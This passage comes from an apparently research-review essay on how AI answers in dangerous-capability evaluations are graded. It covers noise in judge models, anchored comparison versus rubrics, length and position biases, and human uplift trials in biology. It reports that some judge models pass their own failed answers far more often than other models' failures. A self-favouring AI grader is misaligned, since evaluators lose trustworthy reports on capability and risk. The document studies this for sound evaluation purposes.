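But a legal memo can be good in ways that are hard to write down, such as by being persuasive or handling ambiguity well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites the study by Yang and colleagues as a case where quality can't be split into separate criteria. Yang and colleagues are more cautious, and say that their results could also reflect weaknesses in these particular rubrics. Whether bread rises is a yes-or-no question, so a rubric should work better for a recipe than for a memo. The survey also argues that mistakes are easier to list than good answers,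 which would favour criteria that deduct points. That seems right for the common ways to ruin a loaf, but the wrong doses that the medical rubrics missed show that many mistakes are hard to foresee.

The lower-level legal answers were meant to be somewhat worse in every respect, which a judge can notice from an overall impression. In a set of instructions, however, the most important difference may be one wrong number in an otherwise excellent text. A judge who is good at noticing general differences in quality may be poor at finding such an error, and only the planted-error tests measure that ability.

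Finally, the lawyers and judge models compared the three versions with one another and picked a winner. They used no fixed anchor or subgoals and did not score the size of the difference. Like the 88%, the result therefore supports anchored comparison only indirectly.

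## Evidence from repeated grading: how noisy the scores are

A grading method can score better answers higher on average and still give the same answer a different score each time. If the same bread recipe scores 3.0 today and 3.4 tomorrow, a new model's score of 3.4 is weak evidence that it writes better recipes than the old one. Researchers mostly measure this noise by grading the same answers again, which captures only part of it.

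### Three sources of noise

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model explains baking. The score depends on which recipe the model happens to write, since the same prompt can produce a good recipe once and a mediocre one the next time. It also depends on the judge model, which may grade the same recipe differently each time, and on which tasks the evaluator chose, because a model may be good at bread and bad at pastry.

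Averaging can reduce all three, but only if the evaluator averages over the right thing. With T tasks, A answers per task and G gradings per answer, the variance of the average score is roughly

variance = V_task / T + V_answer / (T × A) + V_grading / (T × A × G)

where each V is the variance from one source. More gradings shrink only the last term, more answers shrink the last two, and more tasks shrink everything. For example, take 8 tasks, 5 answers to each and 4 gradings of each answer, with variances of 1.0 for tasks, 0.5 for answers and 0.2 for gradings. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the average, is 0.37 points. Doubling the gradings leaves it at 0.37 and doubling the answers brings it to 0.36, but doubling the tasks brings it down to 0.26.

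In real evaluations, the share of variance from each source varies. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that sampling new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading old ones, so it recommends collecting more answers before adding gradings. This estimate used only three answers per model. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that tasks were the largest source of variance per graded answer on a set of general-purpose questions. Tasks contributed far less on simulated therapy sessions, which all used the same rubrics.

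*MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark on sports and health coaching, warns against confusing variation in the model's answers with variation in the judge's grading. If both the answers and the grades are new, a change in the score could come from either.

### Regrading the same two answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested how consistent their judge models were by having each one compare the same two answers several times. Each comparison consisted of short written points, each about one technical detail, such as which recipe has the better oven temperature. Another language model then checked whether the points in one comparison agreed with those in the others.

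For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge they chose, 77% of the points recurred in some form, compared with 81% for Llama 4 Maverick. When the researchers asked for two and a half times as many points, Gemini had the higher rate, at 81% to Maverick's 73%.

"In some form" is a fairly loose standard, since it includes cases where the judge reached the same conclusion but gave the detail a very different weight. The remaining points weren't all contradictions, though. The judge may have picked different details to discuss each time, in which case averaging several gradings gives a fuller picture than any one of them. But averaging can't remove a false claim that the judge repeats every time.

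The researchers then compared answers from three models with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the gap in quality from the models' average scores on the harmless chemistry procedures.

| Model compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap in quality | Points that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3 | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself | 0.0 | 59.9% |

The judge was least consistent when making the finest distinctions. This is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is slightly more capable than the last one.

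Three rows are not much evidence about the cause, though. Most of the fall came between gaps of 1.8 and 1.3, and Llama was the only model weaker than Claude. Its answers may have contained more obvious mistakes, which a judge would notice every time. The test also counted points rather than final scores, and two comparisons can contain different points but still get the same score.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how consistently two small, older OpenAI models judged the same pairs of answers. Each model compared the pairs 50 times, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Most verdicts were stable, with a median of only 4 to 6%, but a minority were close to random, and for each judge the figure exceeded 20% on eight tasks.

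A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 repeats. On the less stable half of the tasks, it needed 15 to reach even 90%. These figures are probably pessimistic, because the study deliberately paired good answers of similar quality. It also shuffled their order, so some of the changes in verdict reflect the answers' positions rather than chance.

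Setting the judges' temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it can also hide near-ties. A judge that would pick the first recipe 55% of the time at a higher temperature may pick it every time at zero, and the evaluator would no longer see that the two recipes were nearly equal.

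### Regrading with a rubric

Rubric graders look much steadier. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5's verdict changed at least once in five gradings on 2% of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure was 9% for items written by Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, perhaps because its criteria were vaguer and left more room for interpretation.

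The 99% and the 77% measure different things. A grader using a rubric answers the same questions every time, while the judge in an anchored comparison chooses what to discuss. A rubric item can also get the same score each time because it checks for very little, such as whether a certain word appears.

Scores for whole answers vary more visibly. *GREP* (2026), which evaluates computer-generated rooms, had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each of 12 scenes five times. The median gap between a scene's highest and lowest score was 7.2 points. Averaging over ten scenes reduced the standard error to about 1.3 points, or 1.9 for the difference between two such averages, so a 2-point lead would be weak evidence of a real difference. The noise also depends a good deal on the judge. On a smaller set of scenes, repeated scores from Claude Fable 5 had a median standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 2.9 for GPT-5.6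 Sol.

The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* also scored answers one at a time from 1 to 10, without a detailed rubric, and 44.7% of the variance in those scores was noise. Noise made up such a large share because nearly all the answers were good, with scores averaging over 9, so there was little real variation between them. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which used school essays of more varied quality, nine of the twelve judge models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single grading, and the other three needed two.

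Even a little noise matters when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 answers per task ten times. The uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* advises reading the ranking as broad tiers.

These studies used different answers and judges, so they don't establish which method scores long plans more consistently. Rubrics probably do, since they leave the judge fewer choices, but consistency is only useful if the criteria are good.

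### What regrading can't reveal

*LLM Judges as Raters* notes that averaging repeated grades reduces noise but not bias. If a judge is too lenient, its average score will still be too high.

Evaluators can detect the problem by changing the judge. In *CyclicJudge*, differences between judges accounted for over 94% of the remaining variance in the benchmark's average score at its default settings. Averaging over many tasks had removed most of the other noise, but not the effect of each judge's leniency or harshness.

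The choice of judge doesn't always matter this much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed 43.8% of the variance in ratings on a safety benchmark to the judge, and almost none to temperature. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the judge accounted for only 0.2%, but the judges were grading exam answers with rubrics based largely on the official solutions, and they agreed less without the rubrics. Experts can write down much of what makes a recipe work, but there is rarely one official recipe, so I expect the judge's share of the variance for a long plan to fall somewhere between these two figures.

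The judge's instructions can also affect its grades. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's agreement with the reference labels by at most 0.6 percentage points, while replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered it by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The effect differed when the researchers tested another judge on another model's answers, so they don't regard it as a general rule.

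Scores can also vary with the rubric used. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes between regrading with a fixed rubric and generating a new rubric before grading; the second also includes the variation between rubrics. Similarly, in anchored comparison, a new set of anchor answers could lead to different subgoals and different scores.

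### Middling anchors rank models best

To measure how much the anchor matters, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judge models compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 questions. The 866,250 comparisons gave a full ranking for each judge. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the only anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one.

Models of middling strength made the best anchors. With one of the judges, using Gemma 3 27B as the anchor put about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking, compared with about 21 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest model. The o3 model was also the worst anchor when the results were compared with a ranking based on people's votes.

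If two models both lose to a very strong anchor, or both beat a very weak one, their results don't show which of them is better. Shared losses are common with an anchor as strong as o3, which beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. This determines how many questions an evaluator needs:

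| Share of informative comparisons that the better model wins | Informative comparisons needed | Questions needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 to 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 to 341 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 to 52 |

These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the lead with a one-sided test at the 5% level. They follow from the standard formula

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

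where p is the share of wins. Because the lead, p − 0.5, is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Dividing 617 by 0.61 or 0.45 then allows for the ties. The benchmark's 750 questions aren't enough to detect a 55% win rate reliably with any of the 22 anchors.

An anchored score on the 0 to 8 scale retains the size of each difference, so it should need fewer comparisons than a count of wins. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a test that accounted for the size of each win, the total for an anchor of average informativeness fell from 1,143 questions to 930, which is a useful saving but still a lot of questions.

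### Why Kaunismaa and colleagues wanted strong anchors

Kaunismaa and colleagues preferred high-quality anchors, partly because very poor ones would push every score towards 8. They also found in repeated grading that comparisons between similar answers were less consistent, so they tried to use anchors much better than the candidate answers.

This is consistent with the finding about middling anchors, because the two studies measured different things. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured whether a judge makes the same points when it compares the same two answers again, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether comparing many models against an anchor ranks them in the right order. If a professional baker's recipe beats every model's recipe every time, the verdicts are perfectly repeatable but don't help rank the models.

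The repeat-grading test is also weaker support for strong anchors than it seems. It kept Claude's answers on one side and changed the model on the other, and the results were steadier when the gap between the two was wide. This doesn't show that a better anchor gives steadier results, since a terrible anchor should also create a wide gap.

Strong anchors probably do less harm in anchored comparison than in a count of wins, because two recipes that both lose to the anchor can still get different scores, such as 1.5 and 3.0. But the scale needs some room left at the bottom. In the chemistry test, Llama's score of 0.8 put it 3.2 points below the anchors. Marks run from 1 to 5, so Llama's own average must have been between 1.0 and 1.8. A much worse model could hardly have scored much lower.

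Which anchor counts as "middling" also depends on the models in the test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that evaluators who compare only strong models need a stronger anchor, and should keep adjusting it as the models change. This conflicts with the main reason to use a fixed anchor, which is to keep old and new scores comparable. For two or three models, they recommend comparing the models directly, without an anchor.

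### The share of gap closed

Because a score of 1.7 means little by itself, Kaunismaa and colleagues report how far a model has moved from a weaker model's level towards a stronger model's level:

share of gap closed = (candidate − weak) / (strong − weak)

In the chemistry test, the weak model scored 0.8 and the strong one 2.6. If a candidate model scored 1.7, it would have closed 50% of the gap, since (1.7 − 0.8) / (2.6 − 0.8) = 0.5. The share is negative if the candidate scores below the weak model and exceeds 100% if it scores above the strong one.

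The calculation removes some arbitrary features of the scale. If a different set of anchors raised all three scores by half a point, the share would still be 50%. But it also magnifies errors. The gap between the weak and strong models is 1.8, so an error of 0.2 in the candidate's score moves the share by 0.2 / 1.8, or 11 percentage points. If the gap were only 0.6, the same error would move the share by 33 points.

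Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore exclude tasks on which the gap is too uncertain. They keep a task only if the strong model leads by more than four standard errors of the difference:

strong − weak > 4 × √(s²_strong / n_strong + s²_weak / n_weak)

Here s² is the variance of a model's scores on the task and n is the number of scores. If each model's average had a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the difference would be 0.14. The strong model would then have to lead by at least 0.57, so a gap of 1.8 would pass easily.

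The filter removes only the worst cases, because on a task that barely passes, the standard error is still a quarter of the gap. The filter also restricts the average to tasks on which the strong model is clearly better. If both models bake excellent bread, or both ruin it, the bread task drops out.

### Error bars and the eight tasks

Kaunismaa and colleagues average the share of gap closed over the remaining tasks, out of eight, and calculate the standard error as

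SE = (1/K) × √(Σ σᵢ² / nᵢ)

where K is the number of tasks, σᵢ² is the variance of the candidate model's results on task i, and nᵢ is the number of results. This captures the noise from the candidate's answers and their gradings. It leaves out the noise in the weak and strong models' scores, which the formula treats as exact. If the strong model's true level in the example were 2.8 instead of 2.6, the candidate would have closed 45% of the gap, and grading more of the candidate's answers would never reveal the mistake.

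The formula also treats the tasks as fixed. Suppose a model closes 10% of the gap on each of four bread tasks and 70% on each of four pastry tasks, and each figure has a standard error of 4 points. The average is 40%, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which fairly describes how precisely the evaluator has measured these eight tasks.

This error bar applies only to these eight tasks. The results range from 10% to 70%, so another evaluator with six pastry tasks and two bread tasks would have got 55%. If the eight tasks were a random sample of all baking tasks, the standard error would be about 11 points, roughly eight times as large. But experts usually choose tasks because they seem important, not at random, so even the wider error bar may be too narrow.

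Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. Even with 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues could only estimate that comparisons beat rubrics by between 6.7 and 18.6 percentage points in individual judgments.

### The same change scored 39% and 62%

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the same change to Llama 3.3 70B with both methods. The model closed 38.8% of the gap when scored by anchored comparison and 61.5% when scored by keyword rubric.

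Noise in the answers and gradings probably can't explain a difference of 23 points, since standard errors for similar anchored results in the study were between 3 and 5 points. Different scales can't easily explain it either, because both methods' results are expressed as the share of the gap closed. The four-standard-error filter could explain some of the difference if it excluded different tasks under the two methods.

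More likely, the methods reward different things. A model can learn to mention kneading, proving and a golden crust before it gets the quantities right. The rubric would credit those terms at once, while a comparison would keep penalising the wrong quantities, at least when the judge noticed them. The 39% is probably closer to the real improvement in the text, given how many planted mistakes the keyword rubric missed. More repetition would only shrink each method's error bar, and a small error bar on one method's figure doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of method.

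### What statisticians recommend

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a seven-point checklist for reporting judge-model scores. In it, Fiedler asks evaluators to state which kinds of randomness an error bar covers, such as repeated gradings or the choice of test questions. Fiedler also asks them to say whether they have corrected the scores for the judge's errors, to report how often the judge is wrong, and to make weaker claims when the judge is poor.

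The usual correction applies to pass-or-fail verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's recipes, and expert bakers find that it passes 90% of good recipes and fails 70% of bad ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. This correction could work for a verdict like AISI's "feasible", but it doesn't apply directly to a score from 0 to 8.

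The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge makes different errors with different models. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers and the shared rates ignored that difference. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model, which requires more expert labels.

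Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use the judge only to make expert grading more precise. The judge grades every answer and the experts grade a small random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimate = expert average − β × (judge's average on the sample − judge's average on all answers)

Suppose experts approve 50% of a sample of 20 recipes. The judge approves 70% of the same 20 but 60% of all 200, which suggests that the sample contains better recipes than the full set. β reflects how closely the judge's scores track the experts'. If β is 0.5, the estimated expert approval rate for all 200 drops by half of the judge's 10-point gap, from 50% to 45%. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the experts', β would be near zero and the estimate would stay close to 50%.

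If the judge's scores explained half of the variation in the experts' verdicts, combining them with the 20 expert gradings would give an estimate about as precise as 36 expert gradings alone. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions with answer keys, where the labels are much more reliable than expert opinions about a long plan. The method also can't correct for the experts' own mistakes.

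## Evidence on systematic bias

If a judge model adds half a point to every long answer, grading those answers a hundred times only measures the half-point more precisely. The typical error in an answer's average score after n gradings is

error = √(bias² + σ² / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single grading. With a bias of 0.3 points and a σ of 0.4, the error is 0.50 after one grading, 0.33 after ten and 0.30 after a hundred. More gradings will never bring it below 0.3. Consistency can't reveal the problem either, since the most consistent judge in the study by Norman and colleagues also had the largest position bias.

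The biases below matter because they can favour one model over another and so distort a ranking. A bias that affects every model equally has little effect on the ranking.

### Longer answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that longer answers scored higher under both methods. Their judge model rated longer answers as more detailed, and a longer answer has more chances to include a keyword from the rubric. The steepest slope they report for the weaker model is 0.14 points per 1,000 characters. At that rate, lengthening an answer from 4,000 to 8,000 characters adds 0.56 points, which could be mistaken for closing 44% of the gap to the stronger model. They therefore held length roughly constant by telling the models how long to write and discarding answers that were much too long or too short.

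Not all of that slope is bias, because a longer recipe may also be a better one. Holding length constant removes the reward for padding but may also hide some of the advantage of a model that writes more because it knows more.

Keyword rubrics probably favor longer answers more than pairwise comparisons do, because an extra sentence can earn a point under a keyword rubric but never lose one. A judge comparing two answers can count a wrong addition against the longer one, and Kaunismaa and colleagues' criteria treat a wrong detail as worse than a missing one. Rubrics that deduct points for bad advice also limit this bias to some extent.

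Newer judges may favour longer answers less than older ones did. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because better answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. They warn against generalising from one set of instructions and one measure of length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that wordiness still influenced language-model judges from 2026, and more than it influenced a cheaper type of judging model, so evaluators still have good reason to control for length.

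### The order of answers and criteria

Random ordering turns position bias into noise, but having the judge grade each pair in both orders removes it more directly. The evaluator averages the two results, so any bonus for coming first cancels out within the pair. This requires two gradings per pair instead of one, but evaluators who already grade each pair several times can use each order for half of the gradings.

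Position bias varies by judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Kaunismaa and colleagues used, had the lowest position bias of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues studied, at 0.002. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in the 2026 language-model judges it tested.

Position bias also depends on the material. Norman and colleagues measured a modest bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, found that the same model strongly preferred whichever summary came second. Of the 908 pairs where the order affected its verdict, it chose the second summary both times in 794. Order can also affect more verdicts when the questions are harder. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when Norman and colleagues swapped the answers rose from 9% on an easier benchmark to 17% on a harder one. A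 low bias on chatbot answers is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a low bias on long technical plans.

Rubric scoring can also suffer from position bias, because the judge reads the possible scores and the criteria in some order even when it sees only one answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models grade answers on five-point rubrics. They shuffled the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first less than 12%. Another judge favoured the first position, and a third showed almost no preference.

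Reordering the scores alone changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts, although some of those answers were probably close to tied. Reordering the criteria also shifted the scores. For the judges that benefited from shuffling, averaging over three orderings improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten. Evaluators can't shuffle the levels of a ladder like AISI's, because the judge has to check them in ascending order.

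These studies don't measure the two effects on a common scale, so it isn't clear which method is more affected by order when nobody corrects for it. Correcting for order is simpler for comparisons, which have only two orders to balance.

### A judge's own answers

A judge model may also be biased toward its own answers or those of a related model. This is a concern when a developer uses one of its models to grade another.

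Precise criteria should leave less room for favouritism. It's hard to be generous about whether a recipe gives an oven temperature between 200 and 230°C. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether objective criteria remove the bias altogether. Twelve models each wrote answers and graded everyone's. The criteria were ones that a computer program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether a piece of code passed a test. The researchers then looked only at criteria that an answer had really failed, and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

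ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38%), compared with an average of 1.9% of those from unrelated models. Its ratio was therefore about 20, although its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall. Most other judges had much smaller ratios, such as 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two were slightly below 1. On the simple writing instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

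The ratio of 20 is partly due to the difficulty of the grading, because a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle and any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, using only tests that both models in each comparison had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, which is still large.

Some of what remains may not be favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when grading. But whether a judge recognises its own answers also seems to matter. Among nine open-weight judges, the ratio on the coding problems was 1.9 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.7 for those it failed to recognise.

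Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, and took the majority vote of five judges as the standard. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own responses nearly 5 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The two Llama models showed no strong bias toward their own responses.

Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in pairwise comparison than in rubric scoring, at least on the writing instructions, where they tested both. They suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer next to it. The result comes only from open-weight models, because they left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of the pairwise tests to save money.

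In anchored comparison, the effect of a judge favoring its own model's answers should depend on which answers that model wrote. If it wrote one of the candidates, that candidate gets an unfair advantage. If it wrote the anchors, every candidate scores lower, but most of that drop should cancel out when evaluators compare candidates with each other.

Other studies disagree about how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured themselves, 9 marked themselves down and 3 did neither. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found raw differences in both directions, but reported that the apparent self-preference disappeared once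 the researchers controlled for other factors.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a judge that scores its own model too high may raise a false alarm, while scoring it too low may lead evaluators to miss a real danger.

Using several judges reduces self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to about 4. On the writing instructions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no less self-preference when they reasoned for longer before grading.

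### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, provides the best evidence against assuming that comparison is the safer method. They took pairs of chatbot answers and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. They did this both with direct comparisons and with separate scores from 1 to 7.

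| Change to the losing answer | Preference flipped, comparison | Preference flipped, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The judges had seen each pair in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

In a second test, the judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. When both answers followed all the instructions, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed it. When Tripathi and colleagues made the tone more assertive in an answer that broke one or two instructions, the judges became much worse at picking the better answer in direct comparisons, while their separate scores remained about as accurate.

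Assertive wording can also distort rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in the ranking based on pairwise comparisons but moved less in the ranking based on scores. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a new model that merely sounds more confident than its predecessor could look more capable.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that comparisons recovered the intended order of legal answers far better than rubrics did, but both results could easily be right. Putting two answers side by side makes every difference more noticeable, including irrelevant ones. A change of tone may leave a score from 1 to 7 unchanged for the same reason that a small error does. Comparison should therefore work well when the answers differ mainly in substance and badly when they differ mainly in style.

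It is uncertain how far this applies to dangerous-capability evaluations. The four judges were open-weight models that are now old. When scoring answers separately, they gave each a single overall mark rather than using an item-by-item rubric, and when comparing answers, they chose a winner or a tie rather than marking each subgoal. Judges in anchored comparisons are told to ignore style, but the judges in the formatting test were similarly told to assess only the formatting and not to let length influence them. A confident tone should have almost no effect on keyword-rubric scores, but extra words could affect them.

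### When the judge and the reference are both wrong

Suppose a judge model believes that a loaf is done when its centre reaches 70°C. The right figure is about 95°C, and at 70°C the middle is still doughy. If the model that supplied the rubric or the anchor answer has the same false belief, both methods reward the wrong recipe:

| Method | Recipe with 70°C (wrong) | Recipe with 95°C (right) |
|---|---|---|
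| Rubric taken from model answers | Earns the point | Misses the point |
| Comparison with a model's answer | Ties on this step | Loses on this step |

Nothing in the scores reveals the mistake. Regrading gives the same result, and the agreement between the two methods looks like confirmation.

Adding judges from other companies gives only partial protection, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models' answers had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". If the judges made their mistakes independently, they would agree on these cases no more than chance predicts. Agreement among five judges from different model families was 0.15 on the coding problems and 0.31 on the writing instructions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they were wrongly passing some of the same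 answers.

An expert-written rubric is safer here than either method in the table. If the rubric includes "95°C", the judge only has to check whether the recipe gives that figure, so its own belief matters much less. An expert-checked anchor answer would also help, but less reliably, because the judge still decides which of the two temperatures is better.

### What human checks cost

Researchers usually propose human checks as the remedy, because not all of an expert's beliefs come from the text a model was trained on. A baker who has cut into a doughy loaf knows that 70°C is too low, even if the models agree that it's right. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, as the first of their minimum checks, which also include swapping the order of the answers and repeating the gradings.

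These checks are expensive. Kaunismaa and colleagues paid about $171 per pair, so checking 120 pairs for each of five new models would cost about $103,000. Yang and colleagues valued the time their lawyers spent on some 3,070 judgments at about $48,500, or $16 each, although much of that work was unpaid. The chemistry experts also did more work per pair. An evaluator can reuse human labels to test a new judge on the same answers, but a new model's answers need new labels, and those answers may contain mistakes that the judge has not been tested on.

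Experts have biases too. The lawyers' preference for the "excellent" answers largely disappeared when the alternatives were longer. Yang and colleagues cite research on halo effects, in which a grader's overall impression influences the marks for individual criteria, so a beautifully written recipe may get credit for a vague baking time. They also warn that graders may agree because they all respond to the same superficial features. High agreement between a judge model and experts could have the same cause. An expert who only reads a recipe can also miss a mistake that would be obvious to anyone who baked the bread.

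## Evidence from trials with people

Even a careful grade of a recipe doesn't show how many people could bake bread from it, but a human uplift trial can. Researchers randomly give half of a group of novices access to a model, leave the other half with only the internet, and count how many in each half succeed. Two trials published in February 2026 did this with biology tasks, and their results appear to conflict. Models made no significant difference to the main result in a real laboratory, but they made novices several times as accurate at answering questions on a screen.

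### What a trial measures and what it costs

Grading a model's answers gives only indirect evidence of what people achieve with the model, and no evidence of what they would achieve without it. A trial measures both by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so chance and the model are the only likely explanations for a difference in their results. Those results also reflect how people use the model. People ask vague questions, misread good advice, follow bad advice, or notice a mistake and try again, and a trial includes the effects of this behavior without anyone having to guess how common it is.

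Some inference remains, because volunteers aren't attackers and the tasks are only stand-ins for real ones.

Trials are also expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, in which 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, those roughly 22,600 hours of paid participation would cost about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, materials and staff. By comparison, Kaunismaa and colleagues paid about $20,500 for their expert grading.

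Trials with people are also slow. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week trial, so participants had access to different models at the end than at the start.

Developers have even less time, since they want results before a release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran its trials on an earlier version of the model because trials take so long. It then used scores on automated tests to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the released one. So even a developer that runs a trial may need automated scores to apply the result to the released model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company may skip uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, because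 the results probably wouldn't change its risk assessment.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual misuse filters.

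Participants learned the goal of each of the five tasks but got no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it, and five without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
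|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Vaccaro and colleagues use this ratio, which they call U, to define uplift. For the core tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half, so we can't tell from the trial whether they raised or lowered it.

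The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells, a routine laboratory skill, about six days sooner than people without them. Among regular attenders, their higher success rate was also statistically significant. Dropouts probably don't explain this, since each group kept 64 regular attenders. But this was one of several comparisons, so the significant result could well be luck.

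Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the fourth, so an early lead tends to persist.

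### What the null result leaves open

The trial turned out to be much too small, because the tasks were harder than anyone had expected:

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
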